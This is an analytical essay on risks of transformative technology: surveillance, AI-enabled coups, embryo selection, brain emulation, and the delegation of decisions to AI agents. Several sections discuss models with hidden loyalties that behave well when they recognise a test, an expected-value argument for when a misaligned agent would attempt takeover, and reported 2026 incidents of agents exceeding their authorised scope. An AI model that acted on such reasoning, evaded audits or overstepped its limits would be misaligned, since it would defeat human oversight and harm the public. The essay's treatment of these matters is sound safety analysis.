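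The two dangers also differ in how permanent they are. Civilisation could recover from many of the events that Bostrom counts as devastation, but lock-in is by definition practically irreversible. Suppose universal surveillance would cut the chance of devastation from 5 to 1 percent and raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 2 to 8 percent. It would do more harm than good if permanent tyranny were more than two thirds as bad as devastation. These numbers are invented, and the answer would change if there were a likely route to human extinction. But they show that universal surveillance could be a mistake even if the hypothesis is true.

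Another problem is that most of the people flagged would be innocent, because plotters are so rare. In a country of 50 million people with 50 plotters, a system that catches 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag about 50,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each plotter. If the same error rate applied every day, and the errors were independent, an innocent person would have about a 31 percent chance of being flagged within a year. These errors might be tolerable if being flagged led only to a short conversation with a police officer. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

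Narrower monitoring avoids much of this where a dangerous technology depends on something scarce. For biological weapons, Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur work, and a few closely watched companies that make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. These measures affect few people and places. They would not stop a weapon made from household materials, but nobody has shown that such a weapon is possible, whereas DNA synthesis already exists.

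Where wider monitoring seems justified, AI could also limit what officials see by searching records for one agreed danger and revealing nothing else. Bostrom's imagined system blurs faces until an investigation needs them and monitors its own officers. But a software update could add protest to the list of suspicious activities overnight. The police should therefore not control that list. An independent body should approve every change to it, record every search and publish how many people the system wrongly flagged.

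### Safeguards against a seizure of power

Soldiers and officials can refuse an unlawful order, and the machines that replace them could be built to do the same. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to build AI systems that follow the law and will not assist a coup. Testers could check this with simulated orders, including illegal ones that look routine. The safeguard would work best against a crude order to arrest the opposition. A leader who first fills the courts with allies and then declares an emergency may be able to make each later step technically lawful. Machines that overrule an elected government whenever they doubt the legality of its orders would also be dangerous. A system that declines to act and alerts the legislature and the courts poses less risk than one that fights back.

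A military AI system's refusal to obey offers little protection if the leader can retrain it, so somebody has to guard the ability to change it. Suppose any change needs approval from three of five officials, and each has a 10 percent chance of helping a plotter. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three help is about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent if one official had sole control. This calculation doesn't hold if the leader appoints and can dismiss all five, because their decisions would no longer be independent. The officials should therefore come from different institutions, such as the army, the courts and the main parties in the legislature.

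Buying AI systems from several suppliers would similarly limit the damage from one hidden loyalty, unless the suppliers all built on the same model. To counter exclusive access, legislators, courts and outside auditors would need to use capable systems at about the same time as the executive, or at least know what those systems can do. But wider access makes theft and misuse more likely, which is a serious danger if the system can design weapons. A legislature could use a system to analyse laws and budgets without access to its weapons-design capabilities.

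Audits are the main defence against hidden loyalties, and *Here Are The Pathways* lists them alongside secure training systems and protection against tampering with training data. Auditors can inspect the data, trace who changed what and put the model in situations where hidden loyalties might show. But a disloyal model might behave well whenever it recognised a test, and the trigger could be a phrase that no auditor would think to try. One team could test the audits by planting loyalties in some models but not others, and a second team could try to tell them apart. If the second team often failed, a clean audit would be little reason to put a model in charge of weapons.

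Governments may still need exceptional powers in an emergency. With an expiry date, such a power lapses unless the legislature votes to keep it. That helps only if renewal is uncertain. If a legislature renews a power in 90 percent of its annual votes, the power has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten of them. If requiring a larger majority cuts the renewal rate to 70 percent, the chance falls to about 3 percent. The law should also require the government to delete the data and remove the equipment when the power lapses, since a surveillance network that is only switched off is easy to switch on again.

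The Roman republic limited its emergency dictators to six months, and the limit generally held for about three centuries. Sulla then took the office with no fixed term, and Julius Caesar took it for life. Both had armies more loyal to them than to the republic.

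## Enhanced and emulated human minds

Human intelligence amplification would raise cognitive ability by genetic, medical or electronic means. Whole brain emulation would reproduce the workings of a brain on a computer. Amplification is much further along. By late 2026, parents could buy predictions of their embryos' intelligence, but nobody had faithfully emulated even a worm.

### Choosing among embryos

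Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and transfer only one at a time. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. The total is a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or IQ. If the parents choose the embryo with the highest score instead of picking one at random, the average benefit is

expected gain = (expected highest of n standard normal draws) × (spread of predicted scores among siblings)

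Here n is the number of embryos, and the spread is a standard deviation in IQ points. The first term is about 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumed a spread of 7.5 points, so the best of ten embryos would gain 1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5 points. With a spread of 2 points, the gain would be about 3 points.

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. Going from 10 to 1,000 embryos only roughly doubles the first term, to 3.24. Many couples do not get even ten healthy embryos. The top-ranked embryo may also fail to implant, and the first term for the second best of ten is only 1.00.

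The spread depends on how accurate the predictor is. Siblings have about half the genetic variance of the whole population. If r is the score's correlation with IQ once family background is removed, and IQ has a standard deviation of 15, then

spread = 15 × r × √½

A spread of 7.5 points requires an r of about 0.71, so the predictor would have to explain half of all variation in IQ. Current predictors explain much less.

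### The dispute over accuracy

A genetic score can look more accurate than it is. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early predictors picked up genes that were simply more common in well-off groups. Comparing siblings removes most of this error, and parents choosing among their embryos are comparing siblings.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev was sceptical in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. The best genetic predictor of IQ at the time explained 4.9 percent of the variation, and a large study of siblings suggested that no predictor of this type could explain more than 14 percent. Even at that ceiling, choosing from ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points. Gusev pointed out that one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. The comparison is slightly unfair, because test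 errors average out over many children and a real gain does not, but parents still could not tell from one child's test result whether the selection had worked.

The developers of a newer commercial predictor tested it on 4,642 pairs of British siblings and found an r of 0.355, which corresponds to about 13 percent of the variation. The siblings had taken a 13-question test lasting a few minutes, which measures ability poorly. After correcting for this and adding a group of American children, the developers estimated an r of about 0.45 for underlying ability. The table applies the two formulas to each estimate.

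| Predictor | Variation explained | Spread (IQ points) | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score when Gusev wrote | 4.9% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Newer commercial score, uncorrected | 13% | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Gusev's ceiling | 14% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Newer commercial score, corrected | 20% | 4.8 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 50% | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

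The uncorrected result is just below Gusev's ceiling, so much of the disagreement is about whether to correct for a poor test. Doing so seems reasonable, because parents care about their children's ability rather than their score on 13 questions. More seriously, the developers kept their method secret for commercial reasons, so nobody else can rebuild the predictor and check it. They do report that a score made from public data shows the same general pattern. The commercial score's effect was about a third smaller among African Americans.

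Companies are selling these scores regardless. According to EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)*, about 150 clinics offer one company's scores for disease risk, and another company, Herasight, sells a predictor of cognitive ability.

A small gain in average IQ has a larger effect at the extremes. If a group's average rises by 7 points and its spread stays the same, its members become about four times as likely to score above 145. But if 1 percent of births belonged to that group, the total number of people above 145 would rise by only about 3 percent. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, though large effects could build up over generations.

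### Editing, and generations in a dish

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting person can pass the change on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. He targeted one gene, but thousands of variants affect intelligence, most of them very slightly.

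If each edit added 0.2 IQ points, 50 edits would add 10 points. If each edit also had a 1 percent chance of causing serious damage elsewhere in the genome, an embryo would have a 61 percent chance of escaping such damage after all 50. Editing also requires knowing which variants cause the difference, while prediction can use variants that are usually inherited alongside them. The technical obstacles are real, although Jonathan Anomaly, who says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away", works for Herasight, which sells the competing method.

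Another approach would fit several generations of selection into a few years. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, combine them to make new embryos, select the best and repeat. Researchers have made working eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells, but not yet from human ones. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, argues in a 2026 *FAQ* that such methods are the clearest path to large gains, because billions of living people already provide evidence about which genes matter.

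That evidence comes from people within the normal range. A commenter on the *FAQ* objects that small genetic effects may not keep adding up when they are all combined, and that side effects could take decades to appear. Benson-Tilsen himself expects gains to level off, since pushing a trait such as brain size too far would cause health problems.

### Brain implants

Brain implants could, in principle, help people who are already making decisions. So far, people with paralysis have used them to control computers by thought, which helps them a great deal but does not make anyone more intelligent. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that implanted electrode arrays usually record up to about 1,000 of the brain's 86 billion neurons at a time, and that inserting their threads damages tissue.

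Besides recording more neurons, someone would have to work out which signals to send back to make a person reason better, and nobody knows how to do that. Benson-Tilsen notes that adult brains have lost much of the flexibility of childhood, that animals are of little use for testing methods of raising human intelligence, and that a year-long experiment on one volunteer yields a single data point. He estimates that each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes could take several years. At five years each, the three increases from 1,000 neurons to a million would take 15 years. He would probably join an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to enhance adults, but without one he expects adult methods to take decades.

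### The case for more intelligence

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that greater human intelligence would reduce existential risk from AGI. He applies a reversal test, a method from Bostrom's work for exposing status quo bias. He thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the safest, so raising it would probably help.

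The test has a weak point, which is that some people could answer its question by favouring lower intelligence. A less intelligent humanity might never build AGI and so avoid its dangers, though it would cope worse with pandemics and many other problems. People who favour lower intelligence for this reason are not biased towards the status quo, and the test gives them no reason to change their minds.

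His more substantial argument is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon must know where to cut and how to look after the patient afterwards. Similarly, building an AI system that benefits people takes more understanding than building one that is merely powerful. Developers can reach powerful AI by trial and error, but they may not be able to learn to control it that way, because the first system that escapes control may leave nobody alive to try again. Additional brainpower should therefore help good projects more than bad ones.

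A simple model shows when this holds. Suppose a dangerous invention needs two new ideas, its remedy needs five, and humanity has a chance p of finding each idea in time. The chance of developing the invention is then p², and the chance of developing the remedy is p⁵.

| Change in p | Chance of the danger | Chance of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 25% to 36% | 3% to 8% |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | 81% to 90% | 59% to 77% |

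In both rows the remedy's chance grows by a larger proportion, as Benson-Tilsen's argument implies. But in the first row the danger's chance rises by 11 percentage points and the remedy's by only 5. A small increase in p adds more to the remedy's chance than to the danger's only if p is already above about 0.74. The argument is therefore strongest for people who think that humanity will find the dangerous ideas anyway. This makes Benson-Tilsen's position slightly awkward. He doubts that AGI is close, partly because he thinks important ideas are still missing, and enhanced researchers might supply those ideas too.

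Benson-Tilsen replies that more intelligent AI researchers would see more easily that their work could kill them. They would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from large numbers of people obviously cleverer than themselves. He adds that if millions of gifted scientists were curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI. He admits that very clever people can deceive themselves. Understanding the danger may also not be enough. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" already understood it, but complained that no company or country could easily slow down alone. More intelligence might help them design a better treaty, but rivals would still have to agree to it.

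### Whether enhanced people would be trustworthy

Relying on enhanced people to make AI safe requires trusting them, and some critics think it would be harder to make them trustworthy than to make AI trustworthy. Developers can inspect part of an AI system's reasoning, run copies of it in artificial situations, restore an earlier version and retrain it, but they can do none of this with a person. Choosing genes gives only loose control over character, and an attempt to produce kinder adults would take about 20 years to show results. Success with one AI system carries over to all its copies, but every enhanced person would be different. People also lie, seek status and often become worse when they gain power. If society came to rely on a highly enhanced class for new ideas and prosperity, that class's goals would matter a great deal.

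This argument has little force against a gain of 7 IQ points, since millions of people already differ from the average by more than that and do not act as a bloc. It matters more for a large population whose intelligence is far beyond the present human range. Even these people would have some safety advantages over AI systems, because they would take two decades to grow up, could not copy themselves, and would need the same food and air as everyone else. Nobody could erase and retrain them, but that is hard to regret, since it is exactly the kind of control Lewis feared.

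Intelligence also differs from good judgement. Benson-Tilsen accepts that wisdom and sanity are probably even harder to amplify. He hopes that if enough people have enhanced intelligence, some will happen to be wise and sane too. The same reasoning implies that some will be ruthless.

### Unequal access and pressure on parents

Benson-Tilsen's argument depends on wide access. He thinks that a majority can usually restrain people who behave dangerously, but that a technology available only to a few would make those few harder to restrain. Strong enhancement would give them a very large advantage. If 1 percent of births gained 30 IQ points, with the same spread as everyone else, that 1 percent would eventually account for more than half of all people scoring above 145. This group could dominate research, finance and government without breaking any law.

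The history of eugenics is another reason for caution. In the twentieth century, governments in several countries forcibly sterilised people whose traits officials considered undesirable. One reader of the *FAQ* thinks today's proposals resemble eugenics in making exaggerated promises that appeal to people's prejudices. Benson-Tilsen answers that eugenics let the powerful decide which traits were good, whereas he wants parents to decide. He proposes rules against pressuring parents, outside auditors to enforce those rules, research to make scores work equally well for people of all ancestries, and stronger, cheaper methods.

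These measures would limit coercion by clinics and governments, but parents would still feel pressure from one another. If most applicants to a university had enhanced intelligence, other families might feel they had to enhance their children too, even though the number of places had not changed. Some couples might have no children because they could not afford to enhance them. Public funding would solve the problem of cost, but it would also involve the state in deciding which traits to pay for.

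### Growing up too late

A child conceived in 2026 will probably not contribute to research before the late 2040s. If stronger methods take another 15 to 30 years to develop, the first people to benefit from them would start work in about 35 to 50 years, and many people expect AGI well before then.

Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic enhancement is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. His reply is that nobody should be sure it will. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in any given year, if it has not arrived already. If AGI would be fatal, and enhanced people would end the danger in year 40 instead of year 50, the reduction in risk is the chance that AGI arrives in between:

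(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

The result is about 5 percentage points if h is 5 percent and about 1 point if h is 10 percent. Even 1 point would be an enormous benefit if extra effort could achieve it.

However, the calculation assumes that extra effort brings the solution forward by ten years and that enhanced people are certain to succeed. If the effort moved the date only from year 50 to year 48, and enhanced people had a 10 percent chance of success, the benefit with h at 5 percent a year would fall to about 0.08 points. That could still be worth a modest sum, since Benson-Tilsen says hardly anyone is working to speed up the technology. But if h were 20 percent, even his original ten-year gain would be worth only about 0.01 points.

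A long pause in AI development would improve the odds. Benson-Tilsen makes a pause a top priority and argues that enhancement would give it a purpose, because people would need to use the extra time to find a lasting solution. He considers finding it a year earlier as valuable as extending the pause by a year. So the value of enhancing children depends heavily on whether treaties and inspections can hold AI back until those children grow up.

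### From a brain to a program

Whole brain emulation would not have to wait for children to grow up, but it requires far more new science. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes it from simulation. A simulation matches what a brain does, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if you asked it about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would use the stored memory or report that there was none.

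Building an emulation involves scanning, modelling and simulation. To scan a brain, researchers preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them in enough detail to see the synapses, the connections between neurons. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome.

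A connectome does not show how the neurons behave. Modellers also need equations for how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, and they set the values in these equations using recordings from living animals. They then run the equations on a computer and connect the model to a real or virtual body, so that the model receives sensory input and produces movements. If the model behaves differently from the animal, something is missing from the data or the equations.

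The table, drawn from the work of Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons, shows how far researchers had come.

| Brain | Neurons | Wiring | Recording of activity | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete for several worms | About half the neurons | Basic movements in a virtual body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for several flies | Tens of thousands of neurons | Some feeding and grooming circuits |
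| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Imaged; corrections under way | About 80 percent of the brain | Some eye and swimming responses |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2 percent of the brain | About 1 million neurons | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients | Whole brain with guessed wiring |

The human model is less impressive than it sounds. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of normal speed. They estimated the wiring from a scan of one researcher's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells.

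Mapping has become much cheaper. According to Schons, the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. At that price a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. Bringing the total near $1 billion would require a price of about one cent per neuron. New software can cut the work of correcting tracing errors by a factor of about 80. Researchers can also swell the tissue with a polymer until the synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, and colour-code the neurons to make them easier to tell apart.

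Recording every neuron in a living human brain will not be possible for the foreseeable future. Researchers hope that studying small animals will show them how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, but this is still speculative. Emulating learning is even harder. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, points out that most models keep the strength of each connection fixed. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. Detailed scanning destroys the tissue, so researchers cannot watch the same synapses change over several days. If they got the rules of learning slightly wrong, the emulated person might gradually change as if on a powerful drug.

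Schons thinks a good emulation of a fruit fly or a fish larva could arrive in three to eight years with about $100 million of investment. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he says the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it would not be a copy of any particular person.

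### One dangerous transition or two

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether it would be safer for emulations to arrive before advanced AI. People might understand emulations better than AI of unfamiliar design. Emulations would inherit human motives, and their arrival might change the world more gradually. However, somebody would probably later build AI that surpassed the emulations, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one.

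Let a be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, e the risk from the arrival of emulations, and b the risk from AI after emulations have arrived safely. Emulations lower the total risk only if

1 − (1 − e)(1 − b) < a

If a is 20 percent and e is 5 percent, b has to be below about 15.8 percent. Emulated researchers might achieve that if they could work quickly on AI safety. If a is 10 percent and e is 8 percent, b has to be below about 2.2 percent, which would be much harder. People who are pessimistic about AI and think emulations would be fairly safe therefore have more reason to favor emulations.

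An emulated human mind would keep the original person's vanity and ambition as well as their kindness. An emulation's owner could make thousands of copies of a loyal mind, or keep a dictator's mind running indefinitely. Emulations might also be able to suffer, and anyone who controlled the computer running them could abuse them in secret.

Bostrom also worried that brain research might never reach emulation. Developers might learn just enough to build AI loosely inspired by the brain, which could be powerful without having human motives. If b is 10 percent in the first example above, the emulation route has a total risk of 14.5 percent. If brain-inspired AI had a 30 percent risk and more than about a 35 percent chance of arriving first, promoting emulation would be more dangerous than going straight to ordinary AI.

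On current trends, AGI will probably come before emulation, so the question may not arise. The 2026 memo estimates that even with superintelligent help, emulation would take about a year or more after AGI. Laboratory-grown neurons need one to three months to mature, and researchers would have to test the whole process on mice before scanning a human brain. Each emulation would then cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, at up to about five times human speed. That might be affordable for a few emulations serving as trusted advisers, but the memo concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with AI built for the same work. According to the memo, they would probably be no more trustworthy, and investing in emulation before AGI is probably not a cost-effective way to reduce the risk from AI.

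Research on small brains could still be worth funding for what it might teach neuroscientists and doctors. Emulation could realistically arrive before AGI if governments halted AI development for several decades. Those governments would also have to decide whether to restrict brain research that could help someone build the AI they had banned.

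## AI systems that make the choices themselves

Enhanced or emulated people would still be humans of some kind, but AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps and act as well as answer questions, could end up making collective choices in place of people. People might deliberately hand over the authority, AI systems might take it, or human influence might fade as institutions stop depending on people.

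### When advice becomes a decision

A tool gives an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, while an agent makes the decision and carries it out. A forecasting system that puts the chance of a flood at 30 percent is a tool, but if it also opens the sluice gates it is an agent. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a range between two extremes. At one end is a hammer, which is simply an extension of its user's will. At the other is an AI system with its own goals, which helps people only if they pay it or it happens to want to. Nearly everything developers might build lies in between.

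In *Keep the Future Human*, a book-length essay against building AGI, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes AI systems by their autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). A chess program is superhuman but narrow, and an assistant can be general but need constant supervision. He thinks a system that matches or exceeds the most capable people in all three could replace people entirely.

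Requiring a person to approve each decision does not guarantee that the person makes it. An official who has to approve 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. Unless she has some other way to spot the bad ones, the system is making most of the decisions. But an AI agent might take thousands of small actions a day within limits that people set, understand and can enforce, and people would still be making the important choice.

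Firms and governments already act through many people, and *The Choice Transition* suggests that some may become blends of human and machine. A person with a better planning tool is still clearly the one steering, but a government that leaves the planning to AI and keeps some of the judgements for people might be better seen as a new kind of steering entity. Suppose one AI system drafts a ministry's budget options, ministers choose one, and a second system carries it out and reports the results to the first. The ministers make the choice, but the AI systems supply the options and the evidence. The ministers' control depends on whether they could reject all the options, get others, and check the results without relying on either system.

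### How much of AI research Claude leads

AI companies are an early example of such a blend. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its own model, Claude, performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

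Claude led less than 1 percent of this work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, where a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution. In leading this work, Claude was therefore closer to a trusted subordinate than to a research director.

Anthropic rated itself, using its own models and internal records, including Slack messages, to build the index. Outsiders cannot repeat the ratings, and dividing the work into tasks differently could give a different percentage. The index also measures who does the work rather than how much faster it goes. If Claude led a quarter of the tasks but people still had to finish the slowest ones, the next model might arrive only slightly sooner.

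METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since tried to measure the speed directly. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3, and attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. Some employees said in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR had earlier warned in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that such surveys are hard to calibrate. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, which makes the findings harder than usual for readers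 to check.

### Delegation that pays

People will probably delegate to AI mainly because it is cheaper or works better. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons to expect this. A firm can copy a good AI worker for the price of the computing power, and the copy works all night. Employers have to follow extensive rules when they hire people and very few when they use AI. Governments fear falling behind rival states, and rulers may welcome AI officials who never build a power base of their own. Few people will spend ten years training for a profession they expect machines to take over, and the resulting shortage of people is another reason to use machines.

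Human supervision soon becomes the slowest part of the process. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, the same work would take a fifth as long, which is a strong incentive to ask for fewer approvals.

Anthropic's monitoring is already largely automatic. Its agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Software screened every action beforehand and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them. The company is relying on AI to decide what its staff need to see, though this may well be a sensible way to use their limited attention.

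A firm can choose to keep people in charge while competition leaves it some slack. Companies can now act on their owners' or employees' values, partly because a more ruthless competitor cannot expand at will and has employees with consciences too. *The Choice Transition* warns that AI businesses might face neither restraint. Suppose two firms start out the same size, and the one that keeps human approval grows by 5 percent a year while the other grows by 10. After 20 years the cautious firm has 28 percent of their combined business, and after 50 years it has 9 percent. The kind of competition Assadi describes could therefore determine how much a society delegates to AI without anyone making that decision. A law requiring human approval at both firms would remove the difference between them, but not their disadvantage against firms abroad.

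### The argument that most goals favour power

AI systems might also take authority that nobody meant to give them. The usual argument for expecting this, which Bostrom set out in *Superintelligence*, does not assume that anybody builds an AI system to want power. It has five steps:

1. A capable agent has a goal that reaches well into the future, and it plans how to achieve the goal.
2. Money, computing power and control of useful technology would help it, whatever the goal is.
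3. Staying in operation and keeping the same goal would help too. An agent that aims to reduce a city's traffic would expect to reduce it less if engineers switched it off or gave it a different aim.
4. Its developers have failed to give it a goal that includes accepting human control.
5. It becomes able to overcome whatever resistance people and other AI systems put up.

An agent that met all five conditions would have both a reason to take control and the means to do it.

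The claim about most goals is true in a simple model. Suppose that being switched off leads to one outcome, staying on leaves the agent a choice among nine others, and each goal ranks all ten at random. For nine goals in ten, the highest-ranked outcome will then require staying on. With 99 other outcomes, the proportion rises to 99 percent. But developers do not choose goals at random. They train systems to be useful and to accept correction, so the count is a poor guide unless training leaves the goal largely to chance. Those who worry about takeover reply that training rewards a system for finishing tasks, and that getting round obstacles, including people, often helps to finish them. How often training produces a tendency to do this is an empirical question that cannot be settled by counting goals.

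The first step is also weaker than it looks. An agent that only has to book a train ticket by noon gains nothing from controlling a power station next year. But customers want agents that can manage long projects. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that one Anthropic model could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Still, systems could keep getting better at long assigned tasks without acquiring lasting aims of their own.

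Even an agent with the wrong goal may do better by obeying. Say that obedience would achieve a share c of what it wants, a successful takeover would achieve all of it and a failed attempt would achieve nothing. If its chance of success is s, it gains on average from trying only when

s > c

If an AI system can get 70 percent of what it wants by obeying, disobeying is the better option only if it has more than a 70 percent chance of success. If the system expects its developers to replace it soon, and obeying would get it only 5 percent of what it wants, a slim chance of success is enough.

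Attitudes to risk matter as well. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, suggest that a highly risk-averse system might cooperate even if its goals were wrong. Suppose a successful takeover would bring the agent 100 units of resources, a failed attempt would bring nothing, and obedience would bring 10. An agent that cares only about its average payoff would attempt a takeover if the chance of success were above 10 percent. An agent that valued resources by their square root would value 100 units at 10 and 10 units at about 3.2, so it would need a chance above about 32 percent. For this to work, developers would have to instil risk aversion more reliably than they instilled the goals.

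Many researchers doubt that AI systems will become powerful enough to take over, including Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher whom the philosopher Bales cites in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and asks whether humans would then be disempowered. They might not be, just as one company can grow powerful without leaving everybody else powerless. He also points out that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from a democracy losing control of itself.

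AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in 2026, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that OpenAI promised to publish regularly on such behaviour. These incidents make step 4 harder to dismiss, because the developers had intended their agents to respect those limits. They do not establish that any system seeks lasting power, since an agent can overstep its limits just to finish a task.

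### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could lose control without any AI system seizing it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot run without human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. The second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI replaces people in these institutions, both kinds of influence weaken, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

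| System | Why it needs people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Wages take about 60 percent of American output, and consumers do about 70 percent of the spending | Income goes to the owners of AI, or to AI systems, and production follows their spending |
| Culture | Ideas need human minds to create them and pass them on | AI systems create, select and spread ideas, including among themselves |
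| State | Citizens pay taxes, staff the offices and serve in the army | Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, and machines do the work of officials and soldiers |

People could become richer and still lose economic influence. Suppose people start with all the income. If their income doubles while the economy grows 50-fold, their share falls to 4 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if people and AI-run businesses compete for something scarce, such as land. If both spend the same proportion of their income on land, people can afford only 4 percent of it, even though they have twice as much money as before. Food and housing might become unaffordable while virtual entertainment costs almost nothing.

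The argument about culture draws on evolution. Some ideas spread because they help the people who hold them, as recipes and currencies do, and others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. An idea that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them, but that limit would be much weaker if AI systems could keep the idea going. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers covered them, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the personality spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

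For the state, the closest precedent is a country funded by oil. Governments that need educated workers, willing taxpayers and a motivated army have had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Where oil pays for the government, rulers depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The same might happen in a state funded by taxes from AI companies. Elections could continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. The comparison is suggestive, though Norway was democratic before it found oil and has stayed democratic despite having a great deal of it.

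Kulveit and colleagues argue against relying on healthy institutions to rescue ailing ones. If wages collapse, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but that would shift the burden of supporting people onto the state just when it needs its citizens less. People who once paid the government would now depend on it, which would give it economic power over them. Similarly, a state that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain more control over what they read. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation would spend some of the profits on winning over politicians and the public.

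### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out most of what people do when they feel threatened. In the scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He regards this as a form of technological determinism, a charge Cremer and Kemp make against the study of existential risk in general. People respond to what they believe is coming, as well as to what has happened. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, if enough people expected to lose their influence, they could organise and change the outcome.

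Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They expect people to notice the problem, but doubt that they could coordinate against the companies and states that benefit from it. Still, Jedlička is right that their account says little about strikes, new parties or revolts. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" are an early sign of the opposition he has in mind. Such opposition makes a smooth decline less likely, but it could also lose, and it could do serious damage. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a rupture in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, possibly before the technology itself arrives.

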